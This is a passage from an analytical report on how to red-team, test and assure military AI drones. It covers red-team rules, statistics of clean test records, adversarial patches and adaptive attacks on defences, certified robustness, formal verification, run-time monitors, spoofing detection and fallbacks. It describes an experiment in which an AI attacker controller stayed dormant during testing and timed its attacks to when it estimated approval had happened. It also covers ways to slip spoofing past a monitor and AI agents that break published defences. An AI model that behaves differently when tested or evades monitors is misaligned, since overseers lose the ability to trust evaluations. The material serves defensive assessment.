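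That will be difficult for SABER. Anyone attending its experiments needs at least a Secret clearance, and when asked about crowdsourcing, DARPA replied that working on site made distributed operations "tough". The slides list military operators as part of the red team, so the team may still include somebody who would think of an attack as simple as the Marines' box.

### How a red team can mislead

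The rules of a red-team exercise can make a weapon look safer than it is. SABER's red team may alter a vehicle's AI so that it steers the wrong way, but may not take over the steering directly or launch cyberattacks on the other side's command computers. These limits make sense for research on the weaknesses of AI, but in the assessment of a real weapon they would leave gaps that an enemy could exploit. A test report should list every banned tactic and name whoever tests it elsewhere, or mark it as untested if nobody does.

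A fixed script can make an attack look more or less effective than it really is. The red team may succeed only because it knows the vehicle's route and can put a printed pattern at exactly the right bend, or fail only because the defenders know it will attack at ten o'clock on Tuesday. The judge can vary routes and times without telling either side. It also helps to let the red team watch a run and adjust its next attack, since a real enemy would.

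Test ranges can cause a subtler error. An open range with one tank and no barns, washing lines or parked lorries makes hiding look harder than it would be in a village. DOT&E wants ranges to have movable copies of enemy vehicles with the camouflage and decoys that enemy crews typically use. That would be an improvement, but typical tricks are again ones that somebody has already seen. Soldiers also can't safely stand under a diving drone, even an unarmed one, so testers may have to use dummies for the final seconds, and dummies can't improvise a trick such as a somersault.

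A good score can also conceal what the red team achieved. SABER uses this formula:

effectiveness = 1 ÷ (*a* × *P* + *b* × *T* + *c* × *C*)

*P* is the share of normal performance that the system keeps under attack. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from zero to one, and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights that add up to one. The targets are improvements of 10, 20 and 40 percent over the first experiment. With equal weights, some invented results would be:

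| Attack | *P* | *T* | *C* | Effectiveness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: vehicle loses a fifth of its speed | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1.07 | – |
| Same loss of speed, half the time and cost | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.67 | +56% |
| Vehicle stops completely, original time and cost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 | +40% |

The red team would pass its final target by making a mild attack cheaper, and would score less for stopping the vehicle altogether. Cost belongs in the assessment, but a commander needs the three numbers separately. Bastian also describes the inverse of this score as a proxy for security risk, which seems backwards, because the inverse is high when the vehicle keeps its speed and the attack is slow and expensive.

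Neither exercise's main measure separates the worst outcome from less serious ones. By one measure, a ground vehicle that keeps its speed while driving towards a crowd has lost no performance. By the other, a drone that strikes a house has failed its mission, just like a drone that returns to base with its warhead. For a weapon, the judge would have to count unintended engagements separately, as in the tests of jamming and decoys.

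Another problem with the planned comparison is that a 40 percent improvement could come from either the new tools or familiarity with the vehicle. SABER's hypothesis is that a red team with the new tools will assess military AI better than one without them, but the first experiment uses existing tools, and the later ones use the new tools against the same kind of vehicle after months of practice. A second red team that started fresh on the vehicle in month nine, with only the old tools, would help separate the two effects.

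## How much a passed test proves

The imagined drone could fly 30 missions without attacking the wrong thing and still be dangerous. A drone that makes a wrong attack on one mission in 20 has about a 21 percent chance of completing 30 missions without one. Evaluators can learn more by asking which failure rates would make such a clean record surprising.

### Counting missions without a failure

If each mission fails with probability *p*, and the missions are independent, the chance of *n* missions in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians call a result surprising if it had less than a 5 percent chance of happening. Setting the chance to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper limit on the failure rate:

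(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3 ÷ n

| Missions, none of them a failure | 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

Lowering the upper limit on the failure rate tenfold takes about ten times as many missions. A single failure in 300 missions raises that limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

The 95 percent figure means that if the drone's true failure rate were above the limit, a test of this length would have revealed at least one failure at least 95 percent of the time. That is different from a 95 percent probability that the drone is safe. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) makes the same point about formal certificates of failure rates, which give no probability of safety.

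A team can easily overstate *n*. If the drone takes 50 images on each of 30 approaches, the team has 1,500 images and might calculate a failure rate below 0.2 percent (3 ÷ 1,500). But, as Singh points out, frames from one approach are not additional independent trials. The limit is still 9.5 percent. Even 30 separate flights provide little evidence about performance in other weather if they all took place on the same sunny afternoon.

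Discarding flights causes a subtler error. Suppose the drone took off 40 times, and the team threw out the ten flights in which the drone never reached the search area. If jamming caused those ten failures, the other 30 flights are weak evidence of what happens to a drone that takes off under jamming.

When failures are common, small differences in failure rates also take many trials to establish. In one of Singh's robot simulations, distinguishing an unsafe-command rate of 45 percent from one of 46 percent would have taken about 22,900 trials on average, but the limit was 40.

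### An enemy who chooses the conditions

The limit applies to future missions that resemble the test missions. An enemy will try to make sure that they don't.

Suppose one in 10,000 of the conditions testers might pick at random, such as the earlier combination of low sun, thin smoke and lost GPS, always makes the drone hit a civilian lorry. The chance that 300 random runs include this condition is 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰, about 3 percent, so the drone has a 97 percent chance of passing. The team would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance of meeting the condition at least once.

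After 300 clean runs, the team could correctly report a failure rate below about 1 percent. The true rate under random conditions is 0.01 percent. But an enemy who discovers the combination of conditions that causes the failure can wait for the right sun, light a fire and switch on a jammer, which raises the failure rate to 100 percent.

A guided search of the kind described earlier is much more likely to find the condition. But if it finds nothing, the team can't use its 10,000 simulated missions in the formula to claim a failure rate below 0.03 percent. The formula is valid only when the missions represent future use, and a guided search is designed to pick unusual ones.

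Averages across different attacks hide the same problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), which reviews research on testing models against attack, describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. In the worst case across those attacks, the models did worse than random guessing. In the aerial-image study by Mei and colleagues, the model that came first against one attack was not in the top five against any of the other three.

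### An enemy who waits

An enemy can also wait until the weapon has passed its tests before attacking it. Singh compares this to car software that met emissions rules during tests and broke them on the road. The poisoned recognition model described earlier would behave much the same way if nobody painted an orange square on a tank until the war began.

Singh proves that a better test can't remove this risk. The expected number of extra failures after approval is at least:

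H × (v − p) × s

*H* is the number of missions after approval, *v* the failure rate under attack, *p* the ordinary failure rate, and *s* the chance that an untampered system passes the test. In a hypothetical case with 100 missions, a failure rate that rises from 1 to 50 percent under attack, and a test that untampered drones pass 95 percent of the time, the attacker can cause *sH*(*v* − *p*) = 0.95 × 100 × 0.49, or about 47, extra failures. A longer or cleverer test does not change this result if untampered drones still pass as often.

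The proof assumes that the attacker can stay completely inconspicuous during the test, can tell when the system has been approved, and keeps its access afterwards. It also assumes that nobody inspects or withdraws the system after approval. A backdoor in a drone could plausibly meet the assumptions about the attacker, since the test range has no orange squares to trigger it and newspapers report when a weapon enters service.

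The experiments involved simulated robots and software agents, not weapons. In one, the attacker stayed inactive until a team of robots had passed its test. In 34 of the 36 valid episodes that followed, the robots received commands to move closer together than a set limit. The test was very lenient, requiring only three clean episodes, but the proof also covers strict tests. In another experiment, an AI controller playing the attacker had only unreliable hints about whether the test was over. On average, it estimated the probability that approval had already happened as 7 percent during the test and 74 percent afterwards, and it used these estimates to time its attacks.

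Continued monitoring helped. When a monitor could permanently stop the system after too many failures, security violations fell from 12.0 to 3.8 per 24 planned tasks, even though the attacker knew the monitor's rule. Part of that drop occurred because the system was stopped early and completed only about half of its tasks. Violations per 100 completed tasks fell from 50 to 31. The method also requires reliable reports of each failure, and a missed tank may go unreported.

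### A thousand identical drones

So far, the calculations have treated each mission separately. A military buys drones by the thousand, and identical drones can fail together.

Suppose a country has 1,000 drones, each with a 1 percent chance of failing on the first day of a war. If the failures have independent causes, such as bad solder or worn batteries, the country will lose about ten drones. Now suppose the drones are mechanically perfect but share a flaw in their recognition model. There is a 1 percent chance of a common-mode failure, in which the enemy has found the flaw and can exploit it against all 1,000.

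| | Independent failures | Shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 10 drones | 10 drones |
| Chance of losing none | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of losing more than 20 | about 0.15% | 1% |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 | practically zero | 1% |

A commander can plan for independent failures by launching a few extra drones, but extra drones of the same type don't help against a flaw they all share. A requirement that sets only an average failure rate would not distinguish a fleet whose drones fail independently from one whose drones share a flaw.

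Flying 300 of the drones gives a reasonable estimate of how often solder fails. But the 1 percent figure for the shared flaw is a guess about what the enemy knows, and no number of ordinary flights will measure it. All 300 drones also use the same recognition model, so the flights test only one model.

A country could put a different model in half the fleet. If each model had its own independent 1 percent risk, the average loss would still be ten drones, but the chance of losing all 1,000 would fall from 1 percent to 0.01 percent. The chance of losing exactly half would be about 2 percent. The team would have to test both models, and the models would have to differ in ways that matter to an attacker. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of whether AI agents can break published defences, notes that dozens of defences are variants of one training method. An attack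 on one variant would very probably work on the others. Two models that the same contractor trained slightly differently may therefore fail to the same attack.

### Defences that passed their designers' tests

For years, researchers have seen defences for image models pass their tests and later fail, usually because the designers had tested them only against attacks that predated them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) calls instead for testing with an adaptive attack, which is built after the defence is completely specified. The attacker knows how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model.

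Most researchers accepted this advice, but their tests were still too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests by 2020, compared with almost none in 2017. They picked thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and defeated them all, with attacks consistently simpler than those the designers had tried. Designers had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

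One of the thirteen defences made a model's error jump erratically when the image changed slightly, so an attacker had no steady slope to follow. Its designers also trained a version on attacked images and reported that it was 50.0 percent accurate under attack. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the slope over 20,000 random variations of each image, and that version's accuracy fell to 0.16 percent. The model would have withstood attacks better if it had been trained on attacked images without the defence.

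In another case, the designers of a defence for a model that recognises handwritten digits let the attacker change every pixel by half its full range. That is enough to turn any picture a uniform grey, with no digit left to recognise, yet the attacks did not reduce the model's accuracy to zero. The attacks were probably poor. Weapons testers could make a similar check by strengthening an attack until it ought to succeed, and should distrust the attack if it still fails.

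The problem remains in 2025 and 2026, though it is somewhat less severe. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences against patches that hide pedestrians. They concluded that adaptive attacks can "substantially bypass" existing defences, though some held up fairly well. NutNet did best in the ordinary tests, raising the detectors' average score from 31 to 77 out of 100, but it was easier to bypass than DIFFender, which had scored only 56. A programme that chose between the two by their ordinary scores would have picked the defence more vulnerable to an enemy who knew how it worked.

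A defence called PAD remained largely effective under adaptive attack, but it took about 30 seconds to process each image. A drone flying at 25 metres per second would cover 750 metres in that time. In trials with printed patches, PAD also tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the image, which would be a serious fault in a weapon.

Simple ways of cleaning up an image have fared worse. Compressing the picture helped the uncrewed boat off Plymouth against small changes across the image. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested compression on pictures of web-shop pages, and accuracy fell from 40 percent to 8 percent when the attacker knew about it. For a defence that adds random noise, accuracy fell from 40 percent to 12 percent. The test used only 60 shop pages, so the exact figures don't carry over to a drone, but the drops are too large to be due to chance.

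New defences keep appearing, including some meant to stop an attacker who can't see inside the model but can feed it images and read its confidence scores, as an enemy might with a captured drone. In February 2026, *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) showed that adaptive attacks could bypass leading defences of this kind and proposed a replacement. In October, *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposed another. Its main result is the model's performance against the more successful of two adaptive attacks, which is better practice than averaging them. But the evidence still comes from the designers' own tests, as it did for the thirteen defences of 2020.

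How a team combines its results can matter as much as which attacks it tries. Suppose one attack fools the model on 30 of 100 images and another fools it on 30 others. The average success rate is 30 percent, but an attacker who picks the better attack for each image succeeds 60 percent of the time. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends reporting that attacker's success rate.

Tramèr and colleagues believed that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence needed its own attack. AI agents have since automated some of them. In the published version of their benchmark, Carlini and colleagues found that a group of agents together broke 37 percent of real-world defences and 87 percent of simplified ones written as exercises. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 30 percent of the real-world defences. The researchers caution that the best version of a defence might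 survive even if their copy of it was broken. Much stronger models have appeared since 2025, so an attacker today could probably break more than 37 percent of the real-world defences.

A weapons programme should therefore freeze its defence before the final attack and give it to people who did not design it.

### Certified bounds on robustness

An attack that fools a model on 40 percent of images shows that at least 40 percent are vulnerable, but a better attack might fool it on 90 percent. Certified methods prove that at most a certain share of images is vulnerable to changes of a given kind. Silva and Najafirad explain in *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (2020) that training a model on attacked images can't provide such a guarantee, because it relies on the attacks its trainers found.

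One way to obtain the proof is to limit how quickly the model's score can change. If the score can change by at most *K* for each unit of change in the image, and it is *m* away from the point where the answer flips, then:

certified radius = m ÷ K

No change smaller than that radius can alter the answer, even one designed by a skilled attacker. The size of a change is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value.

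For example, the simplified tank model from earlier, with a million pixel values and weights of plus or minus 0.001, has a *K* of 1. If an image scores 2 points above the threshold for "tank", the certified radius is 2. An attacker who changes every pixel value by 0.001 makes a change of size 1 and is certain to fail. A patch that covers 1 percent of the image and changes each value there by 0.5 makes a change of size 50. That is far outside the radius and can lower the score by 5 points, which is enough to hide the tank.

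The usual measure of success is certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying the same way within the radius. For years, this approach worked only with small models. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, extended it to models with one to two billion parameters and improved certified accuracy by up to 8 percent over earlier models of this kind on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs. The case for such work is strong in principle, because attackers have usually beaten defenses that lack a guarantee, and a guarantee also covers attacks nobody has invented.

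However, the guarantee covers only small changes. The 8 percent gain was for a radius of 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, turning a single white pixel black is a change of about 1.7, which is more than that radius. A tarpaulin, a cardboard box or a plain grey square on the roof is outside any radius that researchers can certify today. The certificate is most useful against faint changes spread over the whole picture, and those attacks mostly fail outdoors.

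In *Position* (2025), Cullen, Montague and colleagues, one of whom works for Australia's defence science agency, add that a certificate doesn't show that the answer is right. A model that answered "tank" to every image would earn a certificate for all of them, including pictures of ambulances. An image that an attacker has already altered can earn one too. Rotating or shifting an object usually falls outside the guarantee, and an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to waste effort. Cullen and colleagues worry that users who hear "guaranteed" will neglect other protections. They acknowledge the opposing view that a partial improvement is still an improvement, which seems right as long as the people approving the weapon know how limited it is.

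Some certificates do cover patches. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, the first method to prove that certain objects will remain detectable whatever a patch looks like. It reduces ordinary performance by less than 1 percent. Such proofs assume limits on the number and size of patches, so they don't cover an enemy who uses more or larger ones. When Zheng and colleagues tested two certified defences against one known patch attack, a detector scored about 69 with either of them, compared with 32 undefended and 87 with the best uncertified defence. The certified defences were less effective against this familiar attack than the best uncertified one, but they also provide a guarantee against unfamiliar patches within the proof's limits.

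### Wording the conclusion

No test can support a claim as broad as "the drone is robust against adversarial attack." Cullen and colleagues want robustness certificates presented as "constrained assurances" tied to a threat model, a size of change to the input and a type of data. Flight test results are best reported with similar limits.

A report should present flight tests and red-team results separately. Testers can use flights under representative conditions to estimate a failure rate with an upper limit. After a red team's search, they can report what the team tried and what knowledge, tools and time it had, but they can't calculate the probability that the next attacker will fail from four weeks without a successful attack.

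The list should include failed attempts. Tramèr and colleagues complain that earlier papers on breaking defences usually described only the final, successful attack. When a weapon passes, the failed attempts are the only evidence, and readers need them to judge whether the team tried hard or gave up early.

Clean flights prove less about any single condition than about the whole test mix. If the team divides 300 clean flights equally among the 20 combinations of weather and deception in the earlier test plan, each combination gets 15. The upper limit is 1 percent for the mix as a whole but 18 percent for fog with a decoy. If the team wants to be 95 percent confident that all 20 limits hold at once, each rises to about 33 percent. The flights provide no upper limit for conditions outside the plan. The Department of Defense guidebook warns that black-box components lead to "unknown performance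 in untested scenarios", and a report should name the important untested scenarios.

For the imagined drone, an invented conclusion might read:

In 300 flights over two desert ranges, in clear weather and light rain, software version 4.2 attacked nothing except its assigned targets. For missions like these, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate of wrong attacks is 1 percent. Six specialists with the design documents and the recognition model then spent eight weeks trying to make the drone attack a civilian vehicle. None of the 41 methods they tried, listed in the annex, succeeded. Nobody tested snow, built-up areas or more than one deception at a time. All the drones carry the same model, so a method that defeats one may defeat them all. These results do not give a failure rate against an enemy who has studied the drone.

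An official deciding whether to send the drone into a snowy town needs the last three sentences more than the 1 percent figure, though the programme office may dislike them.

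## Proofs, run-time monitors and safe fallback behaviour

Even 300 clean flights test only a sample of what a drone's software can do, while formal verification aims to cover all of it. Engineers write an exact specification of what a program must do, then build a computer-checked mathematical proof that the code meets it for every possible input. If the imagined drone must reject any command without a valid signature, testers can check that it rejects a million forged commands, but a proof also covers the forgeries they haven't tried.

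The proof depends on its specification and assumptions. If an enemy steals the crew's signing key, the drone will obey the enemy's commands, and the proof will still be correct because those commands have valid signatures.

The microkernel seL4 is one of the most thoroughly verified programs in public use. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the memory. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a proof that seL4's 10,000 lines of C code always behave as specified. Its developers also proved that one program running on seL4 cannot alter another's data unless the system's access rules allow it.

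seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what engineers still have to check by other means. The hardware must work correctly, and nobody may have tampered with it. About 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be right. Devices that can write directly to memory must not misbehave. The proof that secrets stay secret also leaves out clues from timing, such as how long a calculation takes. The list is useful to a red team, because an altered chip from a compromised supplier could defeat the protection without making any line of the proof wrong.

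### The Little Bird experiment

DARPA tried these methods on real aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). The largest aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself. A red team attacked the original version in 2013 and gained enough control to crash it or send it anywhere. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that this took less than an hour.

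Boeing's engineers then rebuilt much of the software. They put seL4 on the mission computer, which communicates with the ground station, and divided that computer's programs into isolated partitions. They rewrote critical parts in a language that rules out common memory errors. The camera software stayed unverified in its own partition. The flight computer kept an unverified commercial operating system, which the team accepted because the mission computer separated it from the outside world.

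In *Formal Methods at Scale*, Fisher lists the properties that researchers proved for the whole system, including memory safety, protection against malformed or unauthenticated messages, and a guarantee that the vehicle would act on authenticated messages it received. Nobody proved that the entire helicopter was secure. The seL4 developers acknowledge that the link between their proofs and the overall security analysis "remains informal".

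According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the red team had all the design documents, source code and analysis results, and spent six weeks attacking the rebuilt helicopter without success. DARPA then gave the team full control of the software in the camera partition, but the team could not get out of that partition or disrupt anything beyond it.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew under attack with a safety pilot aboard. A device plugged into a USB socket released a virus, which stayed in the partition that recorded data. A second attack used altered camera software to try to lead the helicopter out of its permitted airspace. Isolation alone would not have stopped this, because the camera was allowed to send position data to the rest of the system. The team had added a geofence, which checked the helicopter's position and speed against a permitted rectangle and made the helicopter loiter before it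 could cross the edge.

Cofer and colleagues report that the red team found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of the aircraft. This is impressive because the team started with the source code and a foothold on board, as few enemies will. But the researchers excluded some attacks from the start by assuming that an enemy could always jam the radio, and that every command from an authorised user was legitimate, even one to crash. If an attacker takes over that user's identity, they write, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". The disloyal technician in the threat model might therefore still succeed.

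A proof also stays reliable longer than a failed search for attacks, because a correct proof holds against any attacker, however capable, who can't break its assumptions. Better attackers will concentrate on the assumptions and on the unverified code.

*Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025) cites a DARPA estimate that wide use of formal methods could eliminate 80 to 90 percent of the US military's cyber vulnerabilities. This forecast comes from a supporter of the methods, since DARPA developed many of the tools. The paper describes the successes so far as small in scale. MeriTalk, a technology news site, reports that the Air Force has since chosen the MQ-9 Reaper drone for a larger trial, and that DARPA is offering to fund red-team tests before and after such upgrades. Comparing the test results would show how much the methods improve an aircraft already in service.

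### What a proof cannot say about a target

The Little Bird could fly safely without its camera, but the imagined drone needs its camera to choose a target. Isolation could stop hacked camera software from moving the boundary, but the rest of the drone would still have to rely on the camera to report that there is a tank at a certain place. The seL4 developers write that the worst a compromised camera partition could do was send incorrect data, but on this drone incorrect data could kill people.

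The deeper problem is that engineers can specify exactly what makes a signature valid, but nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a tank. Engineers could prove that the recognition software never crashes, that it does its arithmetic correctly, and that the drone never dives unless the model's confidence exceeds 90 percent. All three proofs would still hold if the model mistook a plywood decoy for a tank with 97 percent confidence and the drone dived at it. The certified bounds described earlier don't solve this, because they show only that small changes to the input don't change the model's answer.

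### A simple controller that can overrule a complicated one

In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft went into a dive. A system called Auto GCAS predicted a crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the desert. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the rescue to introduce the run-time monitor, a simpler component that watches a system in operation and overrides it when it leaves set limits. Auto GCAS did not need to identify why the pilot had stopped flying. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system has saved 13 pilots.

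The same design can restrain software. A complicated controller that nobody fully trusts flies the drone, while a simple backup stands by with one safe manoeuvre, such as turning back. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the switching rule, which in words is:

action = the controller's command, if the predicted next state is safe; otherwise, the backup's command

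A system should count as safe only if it is inside its limits and can stay there. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall but can't brake in time. The rule therefore has to switch to the backup while the backup can still recover, in what *Certified Control* (2021) calls the recovery region.

For the imagined drone, the size of that region follows from how sharply it can turn:

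turning radius = speed² ÷ (gravity × tangent of the bank angle)

At 25 metres per second and a bank of 45 degrees, the drone's turning radius is about 64 metres. If it is flying straight at the boundary and takes a second to react, it covers another 25 metres before it starts to turn. A tailwind of 10 metres per second pushes it about 50 metres further during the five seconds it takes to react and turn. The monitor must therefore take over about 140 metres before the boundary.

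This calculation doesn't use the recognition model, so the programme can replace that model without proving the monitor again. It also uses the drone's predicted path, whereas the XQ-58A's limiter checked each command separately. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that designers still need some confidence in the main controller, and that the monitor's guarantee fails if the real aircraft differs significantly from the model it is based on. For example, a damaged wing may increase the distance a drone needs to turn to 300 metres.

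The monitor can also share a weakness with the system it guards. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain map, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). If the drone's monitor used the same GPS receiver as the rest of the drone, it would fail like the boundary check in the earlier spoofing example, because a 140-metre margin can't absorb a 600-metre position error.

### Isolation and hard limits

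A run-time monitor gives no protection if an intruder who controls the recognition software can rewrite the monitor too. Code isolation prevents this by putting critical and noncritical software in separate compartments with narrow, fixed channels between them. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends isolation partly because changes to noncritical software then need less testing. Less testing is sensible for a map display but would be a mistake for a recognition model, which may sit outside the protected compartment but still selects the target.

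According to the guidebook, isolation takes time and money to set up, and a monitor uses computing power, needs its own verification, and depends on safety boundaries that can be hard to define.

Most monitors guard against collisions or loss of control. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the checks to restricted areas and to whether a vehicle has enough of its budget left to finish. A weapon needs similar limits, and they differ greatly in how far a simple monitor can enforce them:

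| Limit | What the monitor needs | How an enemy might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A clock | Send false satellite time, if the clock accepts it |
| Area | A reliable position | Spoof the position |
| Target type | Some independent measurement of the object | Present an object that fits the measurement |

The time limit is the easiest to protect because a cheap onboard clock needs no outside signal. After 30 minutes, the monitor disarms the warhead, whatever the rest of the software reports.

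The limit on target type is the weakest. The monitor could stop the drone from attacking anything shorter than five metres, which would protect most cars but not a bus. It could instead reject any image unlike the training data, which might have flagged the somersaulting Marines. But *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversaries can craft unfamiliar inputs that get past such detectors. A detector good enough to tell a tank from every bus would be another recognition model, with the same problems as the one it was checking.

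### How many alarms are real

Some monitors look for signs of an attack. Suppose one flags 95 percent of spoofed runs and 2 percent of normal ones. How far a crew should believe an alarm depends on how common spoofing is:

share of alarms that are real = (s × d) ÷ (s × d + (1 − s) × f)

Here *s* is the share of runs that are spoofed, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate. For 10,000 runs:

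| Share of runs spoofed | Spoofed runs flagged | Normal runs flagged | Alarms that are real | Spoofed runs among those not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95 of 100 | 198 of 9,900 | 32% | 5 of 9,707 |
| 50% | 4,750 of 5,000 | 100 of 5,000 | 98% | 250 of 5,150 |

The monitor is the same in both rows. A test team will often spoof half its flights because that measures both error rates efficiently, and may then report that 98 percent of alarms were real. A squadron that is spoofed on one flight in a hundred will find that two alarms in three are false. In training at home, without spoofing, 1,000 flights will produce about 20 alarms, all false.

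Crews who learn from this to ignore the alarm will be badly prepared for a war in which it is nearly always right. An unflagged run is also more likely to be spoofed in war. When half the runs are spoofed, about one unflagged run in 20 is spoofed, compared with about one in 1,900 in the quieter case. The test report should therefore give the detection and false-alarm rates separately, and include the share of alarms that were real only if it also states the mix of spoofed and normal flights. Both rates may also change in war, because friendly jammers can cause false alarms and the enemy will look for signals that the monitor misses.

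Error rates measured over only a few runs can be very uncertain. In *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026), a monitor caught all 20 simulated attacks at each of four speeds, from 2 to 20 centimetres of false drift per second, and raised a false alarm in one of the ten normal runs. The true false-alarm rate could therefore be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. If it is 10 percent and one run in a hundred is spoofed, only about 9 percent of alarms are real, even if the monitor catches every attack.

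A spoofer could stay below the monitor's threshold by shifting the reported position slowly. When the drift was half a centimetre per second, the monitor caught one attack in ten. That drift adds up to only 9 metres in half an hour but 180 metres in ten hours, so a monitor that can't detect slow spoofing may still be good enough for a drone on a short mission.

### Fallback choices and how an enemy can use them

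HACMS required that if the radio link failed, the aircraft would carry out its "no-communication behavior". Proving that it always does so makes the fallback more dependable for everyone, including an enemy with a jammer. The crew of the imagined drone could choose among five fallbacks:

| Fallback | What it protects | How an enemy could trigger and exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The drone | Jam the link near the target, then follow the drone to its crew |
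| Loiter | The chance to resume the mission | Keep jamming until the battery runs out, or shoot the drone as it circles |
| Land | People who might be under a falling drone | Jam it over enemy ground and collect it intact |
| Self-disable | Secrets, and anyone near a live warhead | Use one cheap trick to destroy each drone |
| Continue | The attack | Jam the link so that the crew cannot call off a strike on a decoy beside a house |

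No single fallback suits every failure. Returning by GPS is reasonable when only the radio has failed, but if the GPS signal is being spoofed, the drone could fly to the enemy. A drone with a blinded camera can still fly home, while one that has lost its position may have to disarm itself and land. Designers need a separate rule for each combination of lost signals, and testers need to trigger each rule on purpose.

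They should also test how the drone leaves fallback mode. If it resumes the mission whenever the link returns, a jammer that switches on and off can keep it flying back and forth, as the Ukrainian officer described. If it never resumes, a few seconds of jamming end the mission. One compromise is to have the drone wait for perhaps 30 seconds of clear signal before resuming, though an enemy who learns the delay can time the jammer to it.

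For each fallback, the report should include the cheapest way to trigger it, how many drones one attempt affects, and where they end up. A jammer covering a valley could send every drone there into the same fallback at once. That would be a common-mode failure even though all the software worked as designed.

### Which mistake to risk

A more cautious fallback reduces unintended engagements but disables more weapons. The first argument for caution is that a government can replace a 30,000-dollar drone but not a family killed by mistake. Senator Gallego's warning about allied bases also applies here. The HALO Act's rule on lost links would partly settle the question in favour of caution.

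Safeguards that disable a weapon can also get people killed. If a drone holds back from attacking a tank, the tank keeps firing, and a ship whose defences shut down at every doubtful signal may lose its crew to a missile. If the enemy can cheaply trigger a safeguard every day, soldiers under fire may also find a way to switch it off.

The earlier invented flight tests give a rough idea of what is at stake. The drone hit the right target on 34 of 40 normal flights. Under slow spoofing, it hit the right target on 18 of 40 and made three wrong engagements. Suppose crews ignored 1,000 alarms from the monitor described above and let the drones carry on:

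| Share of runs spoofed | Right targets hit | Wrong engagements | Right targets per wrong engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 720 | about 24 | 30 |
| 50% | about 460 | about 73 | 6 |

We can't calculate whether 30 tanks are worth one wrong strike, but by this measure the same order to ignore alarms is about five times worse where spoofing is common. For a drone hunting vehicles where people live, disarming and leaving seems the better default, because a commander can make up for lost missions by sending more drones. For a gun defending a ship far out at sea, the better default is to keep firing. Whoever approves the weapon should choose the default before the tests, as with numerical thresholds.

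### A short assurance case

Proofs, tests and monitors each leave gaps. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes a type of attack that threatens both the HACMS approach and run-time monitoring used alone. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure for a stated use. It shows how proofs, tests and monitors together support that claim. The Department of Defense guidebook advises breaking the main claim into smaller ones that evidence can support, and recording "defeaters", the reasons why a claim might be false.

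HACMS engineers used Resolute to build such arguments from the design. To support the claim that an aircraft obeyed only unmodified commands from its ground station, the tool required an argument that the encryption was correct and traced every path a message could take through the software. It revised the argument whenever the design changed, which is useful for a drone that receives frequent updates.

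For the imagined drone, the main claim might be that on missions of up to 30 minutes, it will not strike anything outside the area its crew drew. The monitor takes control 240 metres before the boundary, which allows 140 metres for turning and 100 metres for an error in position.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Only the crew can change the boundary | Proof of isolation and of signature checks | A stolen key, a disloyal technician or an altered chip |
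| The monitor always takes over in time | Proof of the switching rule; flight tests of the turn | Stronger wind than in the tests, or a damaged wing |
| The position is within 100 metres, or an alarm sounds | Flights under jamming and spoofing | False signals before launch, or a jump in position hidden by jamming |
| After an alarm, the warhead stays disarmed | Proof of the rule; tests of the hardware | A fault or a planted flaw in the arming circuit |

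The claim about position is the weakest, because it rests on tests against attacks that people have already thought of. The proofs can't strengthen it, because they show only that the monitor acts correctly on the position it receives. An enemy who can falsify that position can control what the monitor does. The 30-minute limit helps by leaving little time for the error from slow spoofing to build up.

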